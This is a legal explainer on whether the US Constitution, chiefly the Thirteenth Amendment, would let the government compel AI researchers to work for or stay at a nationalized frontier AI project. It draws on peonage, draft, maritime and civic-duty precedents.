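# Constitutional limits on compelling AI researchers to work for the US government

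## What a state could demand of AI researchers, and which law applies

The main constitutional limit on compelled labor in the United States is the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in 1865. Courts have made exceptions to it for soldiers, jurors and others who owe a service to the state. How these rules would apply to AI researchers matters now because some politicians and commentators want the federal government to take over frontier AI (the development of the most capable models). A takeover would give the government buildings, chips, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but it would not automatically give it the people who know how to build the next model. No court has decided whether the government could compel them to work for it, so lawyers must reason from older cases about farmhands, road crews, conscripts, doctors and physicists.

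Suppose a researcher who designs training methods gives notice at a nationalized project, meaning frontier AI development that the federal government owns or directs, whatever its legal form. A company abroad has offered her a job. People already leave private laboratories in protest. Jacob Coxon, for example, announced in 2026 that he had quit Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Ackerman 2026, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*).

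The government might want four things from this researcher, and they differ in how much of her freedom they take.

- **To work.** The state could order her to do research for the project. It could make the same demand of people who never joined, such as a professor or an engineer at another company.
- **To stay.** Here she took the job freely, and the state forbids her to leave it.
- **Not to help a rival.** She may quit, and may teach or do nothing at all, but she may not take the job abroad.
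- **To keep silent.** She may take almost any job, provided she does not disclose what she learned in the old one.

The Thirteenth Amendment matters most when the state orders researchers to work or to stay in their jobs, because a ban on helping rivals or a duty of secrecy still leaves them free to quit.

### Why the people matter

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years doing technical work at a frontier laboratory, argues that an AI laboratory differs from a steel mill because it depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that its holders have never written down and perhaps could not. A government that seized a steel mill could keep it running for a while from the manuals, but no reliable recipe exists for a better model. Researchers pick the settings of a training run partly by guesswork, bet that the results of small experiments will hold at a larger scale,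 and often cannot explain why a run went well or badly. The government can order a company to hand over its data and code, but not the judgment of the people who produced them. It can also replace the chief executive, but it still has no way to make a researcher "show up and sprint 80 hours a week".

jhallard imagines a laboratory that the government forces to retrain a model against its staff's convictions. The work takes twice as long as usual, three or four senior people leave within a month, and the resulting reorganization slows everyone else. The scenario is invented and rests on one insider's intuition. Meta provides firmer evidence. It hired leading researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, and by jhallard's account in 2026, it had still not regained a place beside the top American laboratories. If willing recruits on that pay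 did not make a leading team, unwilling ones seem unlikely to. But the Meta case also suggests that the knowledge sits in a group more than in any one member, so a project may lose little from a single resignation but suffer when several people leave together.

The state has less financial leverage over AI researchers than over most workers, because a raise will not keep those who are already rich and a fine may not deter them. jhallard writes that many core researchers already have fortunes of ten million dollars or more.

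How long this stays true depends on how much of the research AI models take over. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from about 1% earlier in the year. In August, Claude worked with people on more than 90% of the research and did none of it fully autonomously, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report on KSL.

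Those shares measure work, but the tacit-knowledge argument is about judgment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a model into research and engineering, which covers code, infrastructure and the supervision of training. Judgment matters most in research, and the gap between AI and human researchers is closing there too. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that Claude chose worse. But in November 2026 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology, tested Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our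 latest work*.

In jhallard's view, automating AI research would make laboratories easier for the government to control. A laboratory with 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, while one with 15 executives in charge of automated research looks much like a defense contractor, which Washington has decades of practice in managing. The government might therefore wait for automation. The labor of the researcher with the job offer would then be worth less to the state, which would have less reason to make her work or stay. Her knowledge of the methods would lose much less value, because a rival with weaker models would still pay for it. The pressure on her would shift toward restricting where she works next and what she discloses, and the Thirteenth Amendment gives her little help against such restrictions.

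### Three constitutional texts

The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery and "involuntary servitude" in the United States and "any place subject to their jurisdiction", except "as a punishment for crime whereof the party shall have been duly convicted". Involuntary servitude is, in short, work compelled by force, threat of force or legal punishment. The ban binds private employers as well as the government, and it protects foreigners as well as citizens. The text makes no exception for war, emergencies or good pay. The courts added exceptions for military service and jury duty. The amendment's second section lets Congress enforce the ban by legislation.

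Article I, Section 8 gives Congress the power "To raise and support Armies", but limits appropriations for them to two years. Neighboring clauses let Congress maintain a navy, make rules for the armed forces, and pass laws "necessary and proper" to carry out its powers. None of these clauses mentions conscription, which is compulsory enrollment in the armed forces, but the Supreme Court has held since 1918 that the power to raise armies includes it. Because the power belongs to Congress, a president cannot start a draft without its authorization. The clause refers to armies, which leaves open how far the power extends to civilians, such as those who write AI training code.

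The Due Process Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving any person of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". At a minimum, the government must normally tell people what it intends to do and give them a chance to answer. Courts also read the clause to bar some restraints that lack a good enough reason, even if the procedure is fair. The clause applies to travel bans, limits on a person's choice of work and, to some degree, the loss of a security clearance, the official permission to see classified information. It protects people less than the Thirteenth Amendment does, since the government can often satisfy it with better reasons and a hearing. A duty of silence also raises a question under the First Amendment's protection of speech.

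### A constitutional limit and a missing statute

"The government cannot draft an AI researcher" may mean that the Constitution forbids it, in which case only an amendment or a new Supreme Court interpretation would remove the obstacle. It may also mean that Congress has passed no law allowing it, in which case a vote in both houses and the president's signature would be enough. The military draft is an example of the second meaning. The Supreme Court has upheld conscription, but the government cannot induct anyone at present because Congress let the general authority to do so expire in 1973.

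Writing about AI and nationalization often conflates the two. jhallard, who leaves the legal analysis to others, assumes that "when the stakes are high enough, the government can change the rules". That is a fair assumption about statutes, and fairer still about regulations, which an agency can rewrite without a vote in Congress. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly predicts that if employees revolt against defense work, officials will look for statutory tools, leverage in procurement, export controls (licensing rules on sending technology to foreigners) and powers like those of the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that lets the president direct companies' production for national defense. Congress can expand all of these, but it cannot override the Thirteenth Amendment by statute, so high stakes do not settle whether the government can demand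 that researchers work or stay in their jobs.

Enforcing a constitutional right in court also takes time, so a researcher who defies an unlawful order may face prosecution, or lose her clearance, months before a judge rules in her favor.

### How her legal status changes the answer

Much depends on who employs the researcher, and that depends on the kind of takeover. Advocates of nationalization propose different kinds. Ackerman, a journalist, would use the Defense Production Act to take the companies from their owners without compensation. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) calls for the government to step in if investors will not, in the hope of models that serve democratic values over corporate profit. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public stake of 50% in the large AI companies. Even Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI,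 has mused that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project" (quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*), using the industry's name for artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human abilities. He added that nationalization did not seem very likely on the current trajectory, Futurism reports.

Opponents also object to the milder versions. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that equity stakes and outright ownership would both replace competition with political decisions. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended an AI program modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, and in 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, used the name for the AI race. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan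 Project Mindset*, thinks the comparison is misdirecting policy.

The Cairo Review expects a slower process than either camp describes. Washington would first require reports and tests, then gain a say in which models companies release, and then move some development into classified programs, while the companies remained privately owned. The government would take ownership only if those steps failed or a crisis struck. Without government ownership, researchers would remain private employees, perhaps with security clearances. The Pentagon's threat in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic fits this pattern because it targeted the company rather than any named engineer.

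The table sets out the researcher's position under present law. One of the first four rows applies to her based on her employment, and one of the last two based on her citizenship.

| Her status | May she quit? | What the state can use |
|---|---|---|
| Employee of a private laboratory | Yes, though her contract may set terms | Orders to the company; lawsuits over trade secrets |
| Employee of a government contractor | Yes; the government's contract binds the company | Her clearance and secrecy agreement; pressure on the company |
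| Federal civilian employee | Yes, at any time, under a federal regulation | Her clearance and secrecy duties; a change to the regulation |
| Member of the armed forces | No, unless her term ends or the service releases her | Military orders, with criminal penalties |
| US citizen | Citizenship does not affect the answer | Limits on her passport; a draft, if Congress revives it and includes her |
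| Foreign national on a work visa | Yes, but her right to remain may end with the job | Visa decisions; licenses to share controlled technology with her |

Oddly, outright government ownership would give a researcher the clearest right to leave. Under section 715.202 of Title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, "An employee is free to resign at any time" and may set the date herself. The rule dates from 1968 and covers the executive departments and "Government-owned or controlled corporations", a form that a nationalized laboratory could well take. It applies however badly the agency needs her. The *Pandemic FAQ* from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal civil service, states that an agency may not refuse a resignation even when a pandemic has made the employee necessary. The agency has discretion only if she later asks to withdraw her resignation, which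 it may refuse for a valid reason, such as having already hired a replacement.

This rule is generous, but the executive branch wrote it and could amend it, so a government determined to keep its researchers could remove this obstacle without going to Congress. A government researcher would then have to rely on the Thirteenth Amendment, as a private employee would from the start.

In the armed forces, her position would be nearly the opposite. An enlisted soldier who walks off the job commits a crime under military law, and the service may refuse an officer's resignation. If the government could lawfully put the project's staff into the armed forces, it would gain the power to make them work and stay. It would not gain their best effort, and they might work as slowly and resentfully as the staff in jhallard's laboratory.

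Foreign nationals are exposed to less obvious pressure through their visas. By jhallard's account, a meaningful share of frontier laboratories' staff hold a second citizenship or a visa such as the H-1B, for skilled workers, or the O-1, for people of extraordinary ability. One of several ways jhallard lists for the government to apply pressure is to speed up visa renewals for companies that cooperate. Both the H-1B and the O-1 depend on a sponsor. A researcher who holds one can legally quit, but she then generally has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave the country. Ordinary visa rules of this kind do not amount to forced labor, but deliberate threats could. In *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed that threatening an immigrant with deportation could be the sort of legal coercion that produces involuntary servitude.

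## Bailey v. Alabama and the right to quit a job

The Supreme Court developed the right to quit a job in a series of Thirteenth Amendment cases about peonage, which is forced work to pay off a debt to an employer. The amendment itself does not mention quitting. Most of the workers involved were poor laborers in the South who owed a few dollars, but the rules from those cases are general. They are the main reason to doubt that the government could punish an AI researcher for resigning.

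### A farm contract treated as fraud

On December 26, 1907, Alonzo Bailey agreed to work for a year as a farmhand for the Riverside Company, a corporate farm in Montgomery County, Alabama. Under the contract, reproduced in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alonzo Bailey v. State of Alabama* (1911), he received $15 in advance and promised "respectful and faithful service" for $12 a month. The company would keep $1.25 of his monthly wages toward the advance, so repaying it would take the full year. He worked through January and three or four days of February, then left without repaying the money, for reasons not given in the trial record.

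An employer in this position would normally sue for the $15. Alabama instead prosecuted Bailey for fraud. State law punished any worker who took an advance on a written labor contract, intending to cheat the employer, and then left without repaying it. Prosecutors had found the intent hard to prove, because a man who quits in February may have meant to stay when he signed in December. In 1903 the legislature made the failure to work or repay, without just cause, "prima facie evidence" of fraud, meaning evidence that is enough to convict unless the accused rebuts it. Bailey had almost no way to rebut it, because only he and the manager had been present at the signing and Alabama's courts did not let defendants testify about intentions they had never voiced.

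The manager's testimony was the prosecution's only evidence. The jury convicted Bailey, and the judge fined him $30 plus court costs. If he failed to pay, he would serve 20 days of hard labor for the fine and 116 more for the costs.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction on January 3, 1911. Justice Charles Evans Hughes, writing for the majority, judged the law by its effect rather than its label. A worker who finished the year or returned the money faced no punishment, even if he had signed in bad faith, while one who did neither could be convicted on that fact alone. In practice, Alabama had made it a crime to leave a job while in debt to the employer. Everyone agreed that the state could not let the company seize Bailey and hold him to his work, or send constables to do it. Hughes reasoned that the state could not use the threat of prison either, because it would keep a man at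 work just as well.

Although Bailey had promised to work, Hughes wrote that breaking the contract exposed him to liability for the loss his departure caused, "but not to enforced labor". Otherwise, any employer could get around the Thirteenth Amendment by having workers sign a contract. Alabama also could not rely on the amendment's exception for the punishment of crime. A state may make convicts work, but it may not define the refusal to work as the crime, since the exception would then allow the forced labor that the amendment prohibits.

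Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, joined by one other justice, and a government short of AI researchers might want to use his argument. He argued that if breaking a contract can be a crime at all, it can carry the usual penalties, including prison labor. He conceded that the threat of punishment might keep a laborer at work who wanted to leave, but he did not consider a law's effectiveness an objection to it. If the contract was fair, he saw no reason why the state should not "throw its weight on the side of performance".

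Bailey was Black, and the federal government supported him, arguing that Alabama's law deliberately targeted Black farm laborers. Every reported prosecution under the law involved a farm laborer, according to the argument printed in the U.S. Supreme Court's official report. Hughes set this aside and said the Court would treat the law as if New York or Idaho had passed it. This approach ignored much of what was happening in Alabama, but it produced a rule that a researcher could invoke, because it does not depend on the worker's race, trade or poverty.

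### From debt to the right to change employers

Hughes took the distinction between owing money and owing labor from *Clyatt v. United States* (1905). Samuel Clyatt, a Georgia employer, traveled to Florida in 1901 in pursuit of Will Gordon and Mose Ridley, two workers who owed him money. He obtained a larceny warrant, handcuffed them and put them on a train back to Georgia, according to Quimbee's summary of the case. A jury convicted him under the federal Peonage Act of 1867, and he was sentenced to four years at hard labor. The Supreme Court upheld the act but overturned the conviction because Clyatt was charged with returning the men to peonage, and prosecutors had not shown that they were in peonage before he came for them.

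That gap in the evidence helped Clyatt, but the Court's definition of peonage outlasted his case. Under that definition, a person may agree to work off a debt and may quit at any time, though he can then be sued for damages like anyone else who breaks a contract. The arrangement becomes peonage when law or force makes him keep working.

States kept looking for ways around *Bailey*. In Alabama, an employer could pay a convict's fine and have the convict work it off, sometimes for $6 a month. Quitting was a new offense with a new fine, which could lead to another term of labor. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down this system in 1914, and it struck down Georgia's version of the *Bailey* statute in *Taylor v. Georgia* (1942).

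The broadest statement of the right came two years later, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pollock v. Williams* (1944). Pollock, an illiterate Black laborer in Florida, had taken a $5 advance and failed to work it off. He pleaded guilty without a lawyer on the day of his arrest because he understood that owing money to an employer he had left made him a criminal. The county judge fined him $100, with sixty days in jail if he could not pay. Florida argued that the presumption of fraud had played no part because Pollock had admitted guilt. Justice Robert Jackson replied that the presumption had helped produce the plea. Florida's legislature had enacted it after the Bailey ruling, in 1919, 1941 and 1943, and Jackson could find no use for it except to frighten defendants out of contesting their cases.

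Jackson also argued that the right to quit protects people who never use it. He wrote that a worker's ordinary defense against long hours, low pay or bad treatment is "the right to change employers". Without that right, the worker has no power to demand better conditions and the employer has little reason to offer them, which also hurts others who compete for the same work. He accepted that society may compel some labor, such as convicts' work and duties owed to the state, but only as exceptions to a system of free labor.

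Jackson used the lumber camps of Maine to show how such laws worked in practice. Companies there recruited laborers in Boston, misled them about conditions and sometimes made them walk 60 or 70 miles into the forest. When men began to leave, the companies obtained a law in 1907 against taking advances with intent to defraud. The law contained no presumption of guilt, but rural justices convicted almost anyone who had left in debt, and the county jail at Dover filled up. Foremen then used the threat of arrest to keep others at work. A law of this kind can keep people from quitting for years before any higher court examines it.

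The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, of which peonage is only one form, and nothing in its text requires a debt. A government lawyer could still argue that the right to quit covers only workers in debt, since all of the workers in these cases owed money. Jackson wrote in Pollock that no state may make "the quitting of work any component of a crime", but this went beyond what the case required, so a later Court could narrow it. Oddly, a narrow reading would leave a researcher who had taken a large advance free to quit, while a colleague who owed nothing could go to prison for it.

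### What counts as compulsion

The Court did limit the doctrine in a case about Robert Fulmer and Louis Molitoris, two men with intellectual disabilities who worked on a dairy farm in Chelsea, Michigan. They worked seven days a week, often 17 hours a day, at first for $15 a week and later for nothing. The Kozminski family, who ran the farm, abused them, cut them off from relatives, brought them back when they left and once threatened to send Molitoris to an institution. Prosecutors charged the family under two criminal statutes that protect people from involuntary servitude, arguing that the family had also held the men as "psychological hostages".

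In *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), prosecutors defined involuntary servitude to include any pressure that left the victim with no tolerable alternative. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, rejected that definition and ordered a new trial. She held that involuntary servitude, under the criminal statutes at issue, requires physical force, legal coercion or the threat of either. The prosecutors had conceded that, under their definition, a parent could commit a crime by threatening to withdraw affection from an adult child who refused to work in the family business. O'Connor quoted an earlier judge's remark that an employee who faces a serious threat may still have a choice, "however painful".

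Kozminski's limits on what counts as involuntary servitude would matter less to a researcher facing a federal ban on quitting than to one facing subtler pressure. If Congress made it a crime to leave a nationalized project, the threat of prosecution would be legal coercion, which O'Connor's definition covers. She noted that in every case in which the Court had found involuntary servitude, the victim had to work or face a legal sanction. But if the project only warned the researcher that she would lose her stock, her clearance and her standing in the field, the definition probably wouldn't cover her, because she would still have a choice, though a painful one.

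O'Connor was interpreting criminal statutes, which courts read in the defendant's favor when their meaning is in doubt. She expressly drew no conclusion about how far the amendment itself reaches. A researcher suing to stop a government order could therefore argue for a broader definition of involuntary servitude than the one prosecutors must meet, although the Supreme Court has not yet adopted one.

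Congress responded with the Victims of Trafficking and Violence Protection Act of 2000, which extended the criminal law to servitude that an employer maintains by nonviolent coercion, as the chapter *Thirteenth Amendment* in the Constitution Annotated, an official commentary, explains. The Act created a forced-labor offense, section 1589 of the federal criminal code, which covers labor obtained through threats of serious harm or abuse of the legal process. Serious harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. A private laboratory that threatened to ruin a researcher unless she kept working could be prosecuted under this statute. The statute offers less protection against Congress, which could exempt a nationalized project from it.

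The Peonage Act of 1867 has the same difficulty. It voids laws of any "Territory or State", and the labor laws that the Court struck down in the cases from Bailey to Pollock were all state laws. A researcher challenging a federal law would have to rely on the Thirteenth Amendment itself, which says that involuntary servitude shall not "exist within the United States", whoever imposes it. In Kozminski, O'Connor treated jury service and the military draft as exceptions to what the amendment demands of "the State or Federal Governments", which would make little sense if it did not bind the federal government.

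High pay would not make a ban on quitting constitutional. Hughes's majority opinion did not consider whether $12 a month was a fair wage, and the Court rejected Holmes's view even though he assumed, in dissent, that the contract was perfectly fair. The government's best reply is that the Court has described the Thirteenth Amendment as aimed at labor "akin to African slavery", a phrase that is hard to apply to a job paying millions. A judge might well feel less sympathy for a rich researcher than for Bailey. But the decisions depend on whether the worker can leave without punishment, regardless of salary.

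The government might do better to compare researchers with sailors. In *Robertson v. Baldwin* (1897), the Court allowed the law to hold merchant seamen to their contracts, even though they worked for private shipowners. It treated this as a long-standing exception in maritime law that predated the Thirteenth Amendment. AI research has no such history. A court that accepted the comparison would have to create a new exception based on the importance of the work, an argument Alabama's planters could also have made about the harvest.

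### A researcher who leaves in year two

Suppose a researcher signs a five-year agreement with a nationalized project and receives a $5 million bonus. She earns it in equal monthly parts and must return the unearned part if she leaves early. If she resigns after 18 months, she has earned 30% of the bonus, or $1.5 million, and owes $3.5 million.

The project can sue her for that money. If the agreement allows it, the project can also seek any losses from her breach that it can prove, such as the extra cost of hiring a replacement. The cost of a delayed training run may be large but would be difficult to prove, because the project would have to show how much of the delay resulted from her absence and not from a failed experiment or a shortage of chips. If she loses and does not pay, the project can pursue her assets like any other creditor. It cannot have her jailed for leaving, and courts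 generally refuse to order an employee back to work.

Congress could not avoid this result by calling the offense fraud. If a federal law made it a fraud on the United States for a researcher to leave without repaying her debt, and let juries infer the fraud from her departure, it would have the same defect as Alabama's statute, even though the debt would be larger. A contract clause consenting to prosecution would not help either. Jackson wrote in Pollock that a state may not command involuntary servitude even where the worker "voluntarily contracted for" it, and the amendment gives no reason to treat a federal contract differently.

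Real fraud can still be prosecuted. Jackson gave the example of a worker who hires himself out to several employers for the same period and collects an advance from each. If the researcher had already promised the same five years to a foreign laboratory when she took the bonus, prosecutors could charge her with deceiving the project. They would need evidence beyond her resignation of what she intended when she signed.

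If the debt is large enough, it can be hard to tell damages from punishment. Suppose the agreement required her to pay $50 million on leaving, ten times what she had received. Under ordinary contract law, courts won't enforce a sum that punishes a breach and bears no reasonable relation to the loss. A private employer that used such a sum to frighten her into staying might also violate the forced-labor statute. The $3.5 million is much safer for the project, since it only returns money for time she did not work. It is also a weaker restraint, because many core researchers are rich enough to repay it and leave, and a rival could pay it for the others.

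### Lawyers and doctors

The peonage cases concerned unskilled work, so they don't settle whether the law can impose duties on professionals that it could not impose on farm workers. Most of the evidence on this question comes from the legal profession, because judges have long ordered lawyers to represent people who cannot pay.

In *United States v. Dillon* (1965), a lawyer whom a federal court had appointed to help a poor prisoner asked the government to pay for his time. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, refused because lawyers have traditionally served the poor on a court's order, and anyone who joins the bar knows and accepts this. *Dillon* is weaker authority on forced labor than it first appears, because the lawyer's claim was for compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without paying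 for it.

In *Family Division Trial Lawyers v. Moultrie* (1984), lawyers in Washington, DC, who wanted paid appointments in juvenile cases also had to represent, without pay, parents accused of neglecting their children. The federal appeals court rejected the lawyers' Thirteenth Amendment claim. It found no involuntary servitude, because a lawyer could avoid the unpaid cases by giving up that part of the practice. But the court said that enough unpaid work might amount to a taking of property, and it sent that question back to the trial court.

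Courts have mostly upheld such appointments because several features together make them tolerable. The duty is old, and lawyers know of it before they qualify. In return, they have a legal monopoly on representing clients in court. The work usually lasts for one case and leaves them free to run the rest of their practice. They can also avoid appointments by leaving the appointment list or, at worst, the profession. But in *Mallard v. United States District Court* (1989), the Supreme Court sided with a bankruptcy and securities lawyer who did not want to represent prison inmates. It held that a statute allowing judges to "request" a lawyer's help did not let them require it.

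Some state laws let officials order doctors and nurses to work during an epidemic. Those who refuse can lose their licenses, and in some states, such as Maryland, willful disobedience is a crime. In *Beyond the Call of Duty* (Iowa Law Review, 2008), law professor Carl Coleman argued that special training and the privileges of a license do not justify punishing health workers who refuse dangerous work. He preferred voluntary commitments. Courts have rarely had to decide whether he is right. The threat of losing a license resembles the choice in Moultrie, but jail for refusing to work looks much more like Bailey.

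### Would "you may leave the profession" work for AI researchers?

No one currently needs a license to train an AI model, so the government has nothing comparable to take away. Congress could try to change that with a statute that requires a federal license for frontier research and obliges every holder to serve the nationalized project when called. Anyone who refused would lose the license but could still do any other work.

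Such a law might survive a Thirteenth Amendment challenge. A researcher could avoid the work by giving up her license, and Kozminski and Moultrie both suggest that having this choice is enough, however painful it is. The argument from consent would be weaker than it was for lawyers, because today's researchers chose their careers when the field had no tradition of compulsory service. Those who entered after the law passed could fairly expect the duty. The burden would also be far heavier, since an appointed lawyer takes on a case alongside other clients, while a researcher might have to work full-time on the project for several years. Paying her well would answer the objection that the state had taken her services for nothing, but she would still lack the bargaining power that Jackson thought free workers needed. If she could lawfully use her license only on the project, she could quit but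 could not move to another employer in her field.

A court would probably look closely at how much work she would have to give up by leaving the profession. If the license covered only the training of the largest models, she could still teach, write ordinary software or work on smaller systems. If it covered all machine learning, refusing would bar her from almost everything she was trained to do. That would strengthen her claim under the Due Process Clause, although courts usually defer to Congress on such rules. A requirement to serve two more years before surrendering the license would be worse for the government, because she could not lawfully quit during those years.

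Threatening to take away a researcher's license is also a poor way for a state to keep her working. The threat is serious for a mid-career lawyer who needs the income, but a researcher who already has enough money to retire can accept the penalty and leave the project. The people most likely to give in would be junior staff and others who need the salary.

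## Road work, the military draft and other duties owed to the state

Jail would put more pressure on a rich researcher than the loss of a license would. Under the peonage cases, the government can't jail people for leaving an ordinary job, but courts let it jail people who refuse certain services to the state, such as jury duty. Some judges call this rule the civic-duty exception. The Supreme Court developed it in a few cases about roads, ships and armies, and a draft of AI researchers would have to fit within it.

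### Six days a year on the roads

A 1913 Florida law required nearly every able-bodied man between 21 and 45 to work on his county's roads and bridges without pay for six days a year, at least ten hours a day. He could instead send a substitute or pay $3, about a week's wages for a farmhand like Alonzo Bailey. If he did none of these, he faced a fine of up to $50 or up to thirty days in jail. A county judge sentenced a man named Butler to thirty days in jail for ignoring his summons.

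Justice James McReynolds, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Butler v. Perry* (1916), upheld the sentence, mostly on historical grounds. Medieval English law had obliged free men to fight the enemy, build fortresses and repair bridges. The colonists brought road duty with them, and 27 states still had it in 1889. His best evidence came from the Northwest Territory, the land north of the Ohio River. An ordinance of 1787 banned involuntary servitude there in words the Thirteenth Amendment later borrowed. In 1792, the territory's legislature ordered male inhabitants aged 16 and over to work on the highways, so the legislators evidently did not think the ban covered road work.

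McReynolds concluded that the amendment did not prohibit "those duties which individuals owe to the state". He gave the army, the militia and the jury as examples and ended the list with "etc.", which leaves later courts considerable room to add other duties. But he described the road duty narrowly, as work for a reasonable time near a man's home.

Florida required about 60 hours of road work a year, while a full-time job on a nationalized project would take about 2,000. Florida also accepted substitutes, since it didn't matter who repaired the roads. A government short of AI researchers would be unlikely to accept them, because it would want particular people.

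### One sentence on the draft

The Supreme Court first ruled on the military draft in 1918, in a group of cases brought by men who had resisted conscription for the First World War. Chief Justice Edward White, writing for a unanimous Court, spent nearly all of his opinion on whether Congress had the power to compel military service. He thought it obviously did, because an army needs men and the power to raise one would not be a real power if it depended on each man's consent.

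White dealt with the Thirteenth Amendment in the last sentence of his opinion. He could not conceive how a citizen's "supreme and noble duty" to defend the nation could be involuntary servitude, and he called the claim "refuted by its mere statement". *Selective Draft Law Cases*, a textbook edition of the ruling by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, asks students whether White was right to dismiss the claim so briefly. His brevity left later courts almost no reasoning to apply to other kinds of compelled work.

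White's argument about consent does not easily extend to laboratory work. He thought the power to raise armies included the power to compel service, and no clause of the Constitution mentions laboratories. Congress can pay for research under its other powers, and those powers are still useful even if it can hire only willing researchers.

### Sailors and the test of history

The Court had already offered a test for such exceptions in a case about four merchant seamen from the *Arago*. Robert Robertson and three shipmates signed on in San Francisco for a voyage to Washington State, Chile and wherever else the master might choose. They became dissatisfied and left the ship in Astoria, Oregon. A justice of the peace jailed them for sixteen days, until the ship was ready to sail, and a marshal then put them back on board. They refused to work, so the authorities arrested them again in San Francisco.

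In *Robertson v. Baldwin*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the sailors on two grounds. Justice Henry Brown argued first that service a man enters willingly does not become involuntary when he changes his mind. Fourteen years later, *Bailey* greatly weakened that argument for ordinary jobs. His second ground was custom. Brown conceded that once courts exempt any public service from the amendment, they must say where the exemptions stop. He knew no better answer than to exempt services that the law had treated as exceptional "from time immemorial", and he traced the punishment of deserting sailors back to ancient Rhodes.

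Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. The laws Brown relied on included one from the Hanseatic League, a group of medieval trading towns, that ordered the branding of deserters' faces. Harlan saw no reason for a free country to take guidance from it. He read the amendment as written, with an exception only for convicted criminals. Thayer, in *Fugitive Slave / Fugitive Sailor*, calls the ruling a low point in the decline of post-Civil War ideas about free labor. Congress had largely abolished jail for deserting seamen by 1915, but the Court has never overruled the decision.

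Brown also gave a practical reason for the custom, which was that a sailor who deserts at a critical moment can leave a ship stranded or in danger. The director of a nationalized project might make the same argument about a researcher who resigns halfway through a training run. But Brown was explaining a long-standing custom, and he did not claim that necessity alone could justify a new one.

### A draft without a declared war

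White described military service as a duty arising from "a war declared by" the people's representatives. Congress has not declared war since 1942, and it probably would not do so over a race with China to build better AI. A peacetime draft would therefore need legal support beyond White's sentence.

In *Hamilton v. Regents of the University of California* (1934), students with religious objections challenged the university's compulsory courses in military science. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them, largely because nobody had compelled them to attend the university. Justice Benjamin Cardozo agreed, but wrote in a separate opinion joined by two other justices that the Court did not need to decide how far government could compel military service "when the nation is at peace".

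The question was still open in 1968, when Albert Holmes, a Jehovah's Witness, asked the Court to answer it. His draft board had accepted him as a conscientious objector, a person whose beliefs forbid military service, and ordered him to work at an Illinois state hospital instead. He refused, and a judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The Court declined to hear his appeal.

Justice William Douglas dissented from that refusal in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holmes v. U.S.* (1968) and reviewed the precedents. Congress had passed the 1917 draft law six weeks after declaring war on Germany. Every dispute over the 1940 law that reached the Court involved men called up after the declaration of war on Japan. Even the Korean War cases had arisen while the United States was still formally at war with Japan, which it was until April 1952. So the Court had never had to decide whether Congress could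 draft people without declaring war. Douglas thought its decisions suggested that Congress could not, but did not settle the question.

Justice Potter Stewart explained in a short memorandum why he had not voted with Douglas. Holmes's case concerned a limited period of service, with the option of civilian work at home. Stewart would have voted to hear the case if the government had been sending a man to fight overseas in an undeclared war. He seems to have found compulsory service at home less troubling than compulsory combat, which would help a government defend drafting AI researchers for office work in the United States.

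On the same day, the Court decided *United States v. O'Brien*, which upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card. Chief Justice Earl Warren described Congress's power to raise armies as "broad and sweeping" and its power to conscript people for military service as "beyond question". Government lawyers would certainly quote him. But O'Brien had raised a free-speech claim, and Warren did not examine whether the power to conscript depends on a declared war. Douglas dissented there too, because he wanted the Court to hear argument on that question.

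The lower courts had fewer doubts about a draft without a declaration of war. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ruled against Holmes before his case reached the Supreme Court, and it cited that ruling in *United States v. Fallon* when another defendant tried the argument. The government also cited appeals court decisions from 1950 and 1963 against Holmes. The Supreme Court's refusals to review such cases set no precedent, but decades of practice carry some weight. The government drafted millions of men during the wars in Korea and Vietnam, neither of which Congress declared, and few judges would want to hold that it had no right to. Courts would probably uphold a new military draft without a declaration of war if Congress authorized the draft.

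### Civilian work in place of the army

Most researchers would be more useful to the government as civilians than as soldiers. The closest precedents concern conscientious objectors, whom Congress has required to do civilian work under threat of prison.

During the Second World War, a draft board ordered a conscientious objector named Heflin to report to a camp for "work of national importance". He stayed away, went to prison and sued for his release. He objected that the camp would pay him little or nothing, although he had a child to support and even prisoners of war received wages. In the Fifth Circuit's *Heflin v. Sanford* (1944), Judge Samuel Sibley wrote that the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, not unpaid service. Pay does not justify forced labor either, he added, unless it leads the worker to consent.

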